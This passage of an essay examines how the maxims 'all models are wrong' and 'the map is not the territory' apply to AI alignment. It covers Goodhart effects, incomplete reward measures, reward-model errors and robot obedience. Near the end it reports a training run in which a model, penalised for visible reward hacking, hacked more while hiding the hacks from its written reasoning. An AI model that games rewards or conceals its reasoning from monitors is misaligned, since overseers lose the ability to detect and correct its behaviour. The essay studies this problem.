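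Christian could accept the statistic and still object to what people do with it. A program that ranks résumés with word2vec might put an engineer John's résumé above an otherwise identical one from Mary, because John is the more common name on engineers' résumés. The program would be unfair to Mary even though it would be right about engineers in general. Christian writes on page 49 that modelling the world as it is "is one thing", but that using the model means "changing the world, in ways large and small". The LessWrong maxim gives the reviewer a good reason not to falsify the statistic, but it doesn't show that an employer should use the statistic.

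In January 2026 members of the forum discussed whether the word "map" wrongly suggests a static world. The metaphor handles change fairly well, since a tide table is a good map of something that moves. It is harder to apply to beliefs that affect what they describe. Sally's belief about the marble doesn't move it, but if enough customers believe that their bank will fail, they will withdraw their money and may make it fail. If it does, someone who asks only whether the customers' belief was accurate will conclude that they were right and miss that they caused the failure.

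Two papers on AI and law apply the map-and-territory metaphor to desires instead of beliefs. *Law Informs Code* (2022) describes an AI system as having "an incomplete map of human preferred territory". *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) explains that the map is incomplete because nobody can list how desirable every possible action is. Even a complete list would not be enough, because a trained system also depends on which situations it explored during training. A cleaning robot that never encountered a wet floor in training may handle one badly, even if its reward function correctly scores everything it could do there.

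Treating desires as a territory has a drawback, because they are less settled than the positions of cities. People often discover what they want over time, and an assistant's suggestions can influence them. If an assistant wrongly guesses that someone likes running and keeps suggesting it, she may take it up and come to like it, so that the guess is right a year later. Christian's complaint about treating people as experts applies here too, because a learner's tastes and skills, unlike an expert's, have not yet settled.

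### Whether anyone can specify what people want

Untangled agrees with Christian's warning about models but calls alignment a myth and thinks he is too hopeful about it. The essay's author used to work at USAID, the American government's aid agency, where every programme had a "logical framework", a plan for how inputs would lead to outputs and how the outputs would achieve the programme's purpose. Such plans assume that people can work out causes and effects in advance.

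The essay borrows its argument from Dave Snowden, a management consultant who divides problems into ordered and unordered. Experts can work out the answers to ordered problems. In unordered problems, which include most of social life, nobody knows how a system will respond until they act, and acting changes the system. Snowden therefore recommends small experiments that can fail safely. Untangled concludes that people who hope to "solve" alignment have mistaken an unordered world for an ordered one.

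This is a good argument against writing down once and for all what people want and expecting the right results to follow. It is a weaker argument against trying to make a system do what people intend. A doctor can respect a patient's wishes without predicting how society will change. Untangled's own advice, to run small experiments and then revise, is very close to Box's routine, which he designed for people whose models are all wrong. If unpredictability made that routine useless, Untangled's advice would fail too.

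The objection is stronger when it concerns many people at once. A million assistants could each do what their owners want and together produce a result no owner wanted, as a million drivers produce a traffic jam. *Law Informs Code* calls aligning AI with a whole society an "even more intractable" problem than aligning it with one person.

Christian hopes that systems will learn what people want without anyone having to specify it. On pages 327 to 328 he looks forward to systems that grasp "not only our explicit commands but our intentions and preferences". He has in mind experiments like one in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by watching pairs of short clips and choosing the one that looked better. About 900 choices were enough, and nobody had to define a backflip. In a passage that Recto quotes, Christian suggests to Jan Leike, one of the researchers, that the same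 method might work for "helpfulness" or "kindness", and Leike replies that this is the whole point.

A December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine quoted the same passage and said it was unclear whether such methods could teach machines the subtler human values. Developers have since trained chatbots on human feedback, and these usually understand what people mean by a loosely worded request. Christian said in 2024 that this training had worked better than he expected. Its success is evidence that a system can often follow intentions that nobody has written down, which is more than one would expect from Untangled's argument. It doesn't show what happens to a society in which everyone uses such systems.

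Learning also doesn't settle whose intentions the system will serve. Christian expects AI assistants to be "the servants of two masters", their owners and the companies that made them, and compares them to butlers who work on commission (p. 274).

By April 2024, when Wood (2024) interviewed him for *Brian Christian*, Christian had gone to Oxford as a doctoral student to work on AI that is better aligned with people. His research there has since turned to reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. People don't have to write a specification for a reward model, but its output is still a number that stands for what they want. Christian's warning about numerical specifications therefore applies to reward models too, with the added difficulty that no one wrote the specification or can simply read it.

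## What the maxims show when a system optimises a flawed measure

Training a chatbot with a reward model amounts to searching for answers that score highly. If all models are wrong, some of those scores are wrong too. Two small calculations, each maximising a plainly wrong measure, test whether such errors necessarily make the search dangerous.

### A score with noise in it

Suppose an employer tests applicants and hires whoever scores highest. Each score is the applicant's true ability plus an error, such as a lucky guess or the effect of a bad night's sleep. Ability and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise therefore accounts for half of the variation in scores, and on average half of anyone's score is ability:

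E[ability | score] = score / 2

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.85. The scores have variance 2, so the top scores average √2 times these values, and the ability behind them averages half the score.

| Applicants | Average top score | Average ability of the top scorer | Average ability of the ablest applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
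| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The test overstates the winner's ability by 1.77 points in the smaller pool and by 2.72 in the larger one, so this error grows as the employer searches more. But the employer still hires a better person from the larger pool. A perfect test would do better, but searching more always helps even with this one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this overstatement as one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Even when estimates are right on average across all the options, the highest estimate is too high on average. Shrinking each score towards the typical value, here by halving it, corrects for this.

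Halving every score doesn't change who comes first, but the correction can matter if some scores are noisier than others. An applicant who scores 4 on a test whose error has variance 3 has an expected ability of 1. One who scores 3 on the original test has an expected ability of 1.5 and is the better choice.

These results depend on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the test measures ability perfectly, except that a marking fault adds 10 points to one applicant in a thousand at random. The average error is only a hundredth of a point. With 100 applicants, the top scorer's ability averages 2.27, because the fault usually affects nobody. With 1,000 it falls to 1.37, because there is a 63% chance that the top scorer got the extra points. With 10,000 it rises only to about 1.5, the average for the ablest of the ten or so applicants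 who got the extra points. This test is far more accurate than the noisy one for almost everybody, yet the employer does worse on average with 1,000 or 10,000 applicants than with 100.

The effect of optimising a flawed measure depends on how its errors are distributed and whether they are independent of the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. When the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated at high scores, and it may then be vital to stop maximising the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) includes a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. In that case, making large errors rarer doesn't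 remove the problem, because any that do occur indicate an even lower true value.

An employer who suspects a fault but can't find it could choose at random from the top tenth of scorers, a precaution that *Embedded Agency* describes. Even if all the overestimation were in that tenth, the average error in that group would be at most ten times the average for all applicants. With 1,000 applicants and the marking fault, that limits the group's average error to 0.1 points. The average ability of a person hired this way is about 1.74, compared with 1.37 for the top scorer.

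### A measure that leaves something out

The other calculation concerns a school that divides 100 hours of teaching between reading, *x*, and everything else, *y*. The benefit to pupils is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra hour of either helps less than the one before. The education ministry counts only reading hours, and the school tries to please the ministry.

| Hours of reading (the measure) | Hours of everything else | Benefit to pupils |
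|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The ministry's measure is equally incomplete in all three rows. Moving from 20 hours of reading to 50 helps the pupils, but moving from 50 to 100 leaves them worse off than they were at 20. An extra hour of reading adds about 1/(2√*x*) to the benefit and takes away about 1/(2√*y*), so it helps only while reading has fewer hours than everything else.

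Under the structural test drawn from Korzybski, the relation that matters is "better for pupils than". The measure preserves this relation exactly up to 50 hours, then completely reverses it. A statistician who studied schools with 20 to 50 hours of reading would find that more reading always went with more benefit, and the ministry could not tell from the data that it should stop at 50.

So the kind of error and the amount of optimisation decide whether a wrong measure does harm, and neither maxim mentions either of them.

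In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which people value several attributes and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. A system maximises a measure that counts only some of these attributes. They proved that if the system settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level, as in the school with 100 hours of reading. If one were higher, the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

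Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this needn't be bad. If everything else mattered only a tenth as much, so that the benefit was √*x* + 0.1√*y*, going from 20 hours of reading to 100 would raise the benefit from 5.4 to 10, close to the 10.05 that the best possible timetable would achieve.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete measure eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. The first condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for any given value, the possible states worth at least that much form a compact set, which roughly means that a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a common reason the second condition holds.

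The school doesn't meet the first condition, since hours can't fall below zero and the benefit never drops below 10. A company that can borrow without limit does meet it. Suppose the company counts its sales *x* but ignores its bank balance *y*, and that *x* + *y* = 100 because each sale costs it money. If the true value is 10√*x* + *y*, it is 125 at 25 sales, −100 at 400 and −8,900 at 10,000, and it keeps falling without limit as sales rise further.

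The theorem shows that harm comes eventually but not when, so a system may do a lot of good first. It also assumes that nobody ever changes the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by regularly updating it to count whatever matters most at the time. Improvement is guaranteed if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Like Box's routine of proposing a model and then criticising it, updating the measure requires somebody to notice what has been left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in its score would then be a real gain, but the system would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

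The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it can do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system whose measure gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards a goal. Suppose a system earns 100 points for reaching its goal and needs 50 steps each time, an average of 2 points a step. If the measure also mistakenly gives 5 points for every step spent at a stage along the way, the highest-scoring plan is to stay at that stage and never reach the goal, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. By contrast, the errors in the employer's noisy test were typically as large as the differences in ability, and searching harder still helped.

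### The second steak

A system that infers people's preferences from their choices can also treat a gap in its model as an error by the person. On page 299 of *The Alignment Problem*, Christian imagines someone who orders a steak dinner at six o'clock and turns down another at seven. If the system's model can only represent steak as good or bad, it can't explain both choices, so the system treats one as an error.

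If a steak always has the value θ, the person's order at six implies that θ is positive, and their refusal of a second at seven implies that it is negative. Adding a feature for having just eaten removes the contradiction. If a steak is worth 2 and having just eaten subtracts 3, the value is 2 at six and −1 at seven. Without this feature, a system that has seen the person order many steaks will infer a positive θ and may serve the second steak over their objections.

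Christian was explaining a result from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). They compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person values and then does whatever seems best. The person knows what they value but may give the wrong order. Milli and colleagues proved that if the second robot's model is right and it makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better if the person makes mistakes.

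They then ran simulations in which the robot's model was wrong. The robot chose from ten actions, each with a value that depended on several features. When its model lacked some of these features, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. When its model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the true model, and still did better than the obedient robot.

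Both of those models were wrong, but only the one with missing features made the robot perform worse than an obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features, which runs against Box's preference for economical models. An unnecessary feature does little harm here because the robot can learn from further orders to ignore it, but it can't learn about a feature missing from its model.

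They also gave the robot a way to detect when its model might be wrong. It obeys the first ten orders and checks separately whether each could be the best choice under some set of values its model allows. If a diner who can order zero, one or two steaks asks for exactly one, no fixed value of θ makes that the best choice, so the model must be missing something or the diner has made a mistake. If too many orders fail the check, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved its results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were. But the check would not catch the problem in Christian's example, because each of the diner's two choices makes sense on its own.

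### Evidence from trained systems

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues looked for such errors in ten publicly available reward models. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, which are words, parts of words and fragments of computer code.

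Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. One ranked "LOVE" first and the other "freedom". The second model also ranked "homosexuals" almost last, among fragments of code. The researchers suggest that the training data disproportionately mention such groups in examples of unacceptable answers.

They then compared the models with people, using a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users about some 7,500 things. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.29 between a model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as people did, while two models agreed on about 78%. People ranked the universe first, but the models ranked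 it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 203rd with people and 6,591st with the models.

Some of the disagreement arises because the website's users are not a representative sample of the public and saw pictures that the models were not given. But the models also agreed with one another more than with people, which suggests that they share some errors. Averaging several reward models would reduce the errors specific to each model but not the shared ones.

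Most of this study measured errors without optimising anything, but in one part an algorithm repeatedly swapped tokens to raise the score that one model gave to an answer. The highest-scoring single token, "LOVE", scored 4.56. The search found that putting a pair of asterisks on each side of the word, as people do to make it bold, raised the score to 9.05. One high-scoring longer answer contained the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" These errors resemble the employer's marking fault, because few ordinary answers would trigger them but a search for high scores finds them.

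Christian and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these scores. Developers who do so usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original way of writing, which should rule out most gibberish. The penalty would be less effective against another error the study found, a tendency to score common words more highly, because a chatbot can favour common words and still write normal English. For the question about the greatest thing ever, five of the ten models still showed this tendency after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The researchers suspect that this bias contributes to bland answers.

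Google has published a case in which training acted on a flawed measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to safety for a new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. Models like this one write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to score well without doing the task properly. In one small training run, not part of any product, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning.

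Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During the run, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

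At the start of the run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning was a useful guide to what the model was doing, but training against it made it less useful. Unlike the employer's test, which stayed the same when more people took it, this measure changed with use. That contradicts the assumption Christian criticised, that a model does not change what it describes. A single small run can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a measure can be good enough for monitoring a system and unsuitable for training it.

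### Checking an argument that cites the maxims

Someone who quotes either maxim as a warning about an AI system should be able to answer five questions:

1. Which model is wrong? "The reward model" is an answer, and "AI" is too vague to check.
2. What are people using it for? Predicting, monitoring and training make different demands on the same model.
3. Which relation does it have to preserve? In optimisation this is usually which of two options is better, and it has to hold for the unusual options that a search may reach.
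4. Which error matters for that use? It might be noise, a rare fault or something the model leaves out.
5. What does optimisation do to that error? More searching may still help, it may help up to a point, or it may make the measure itself less accurate.
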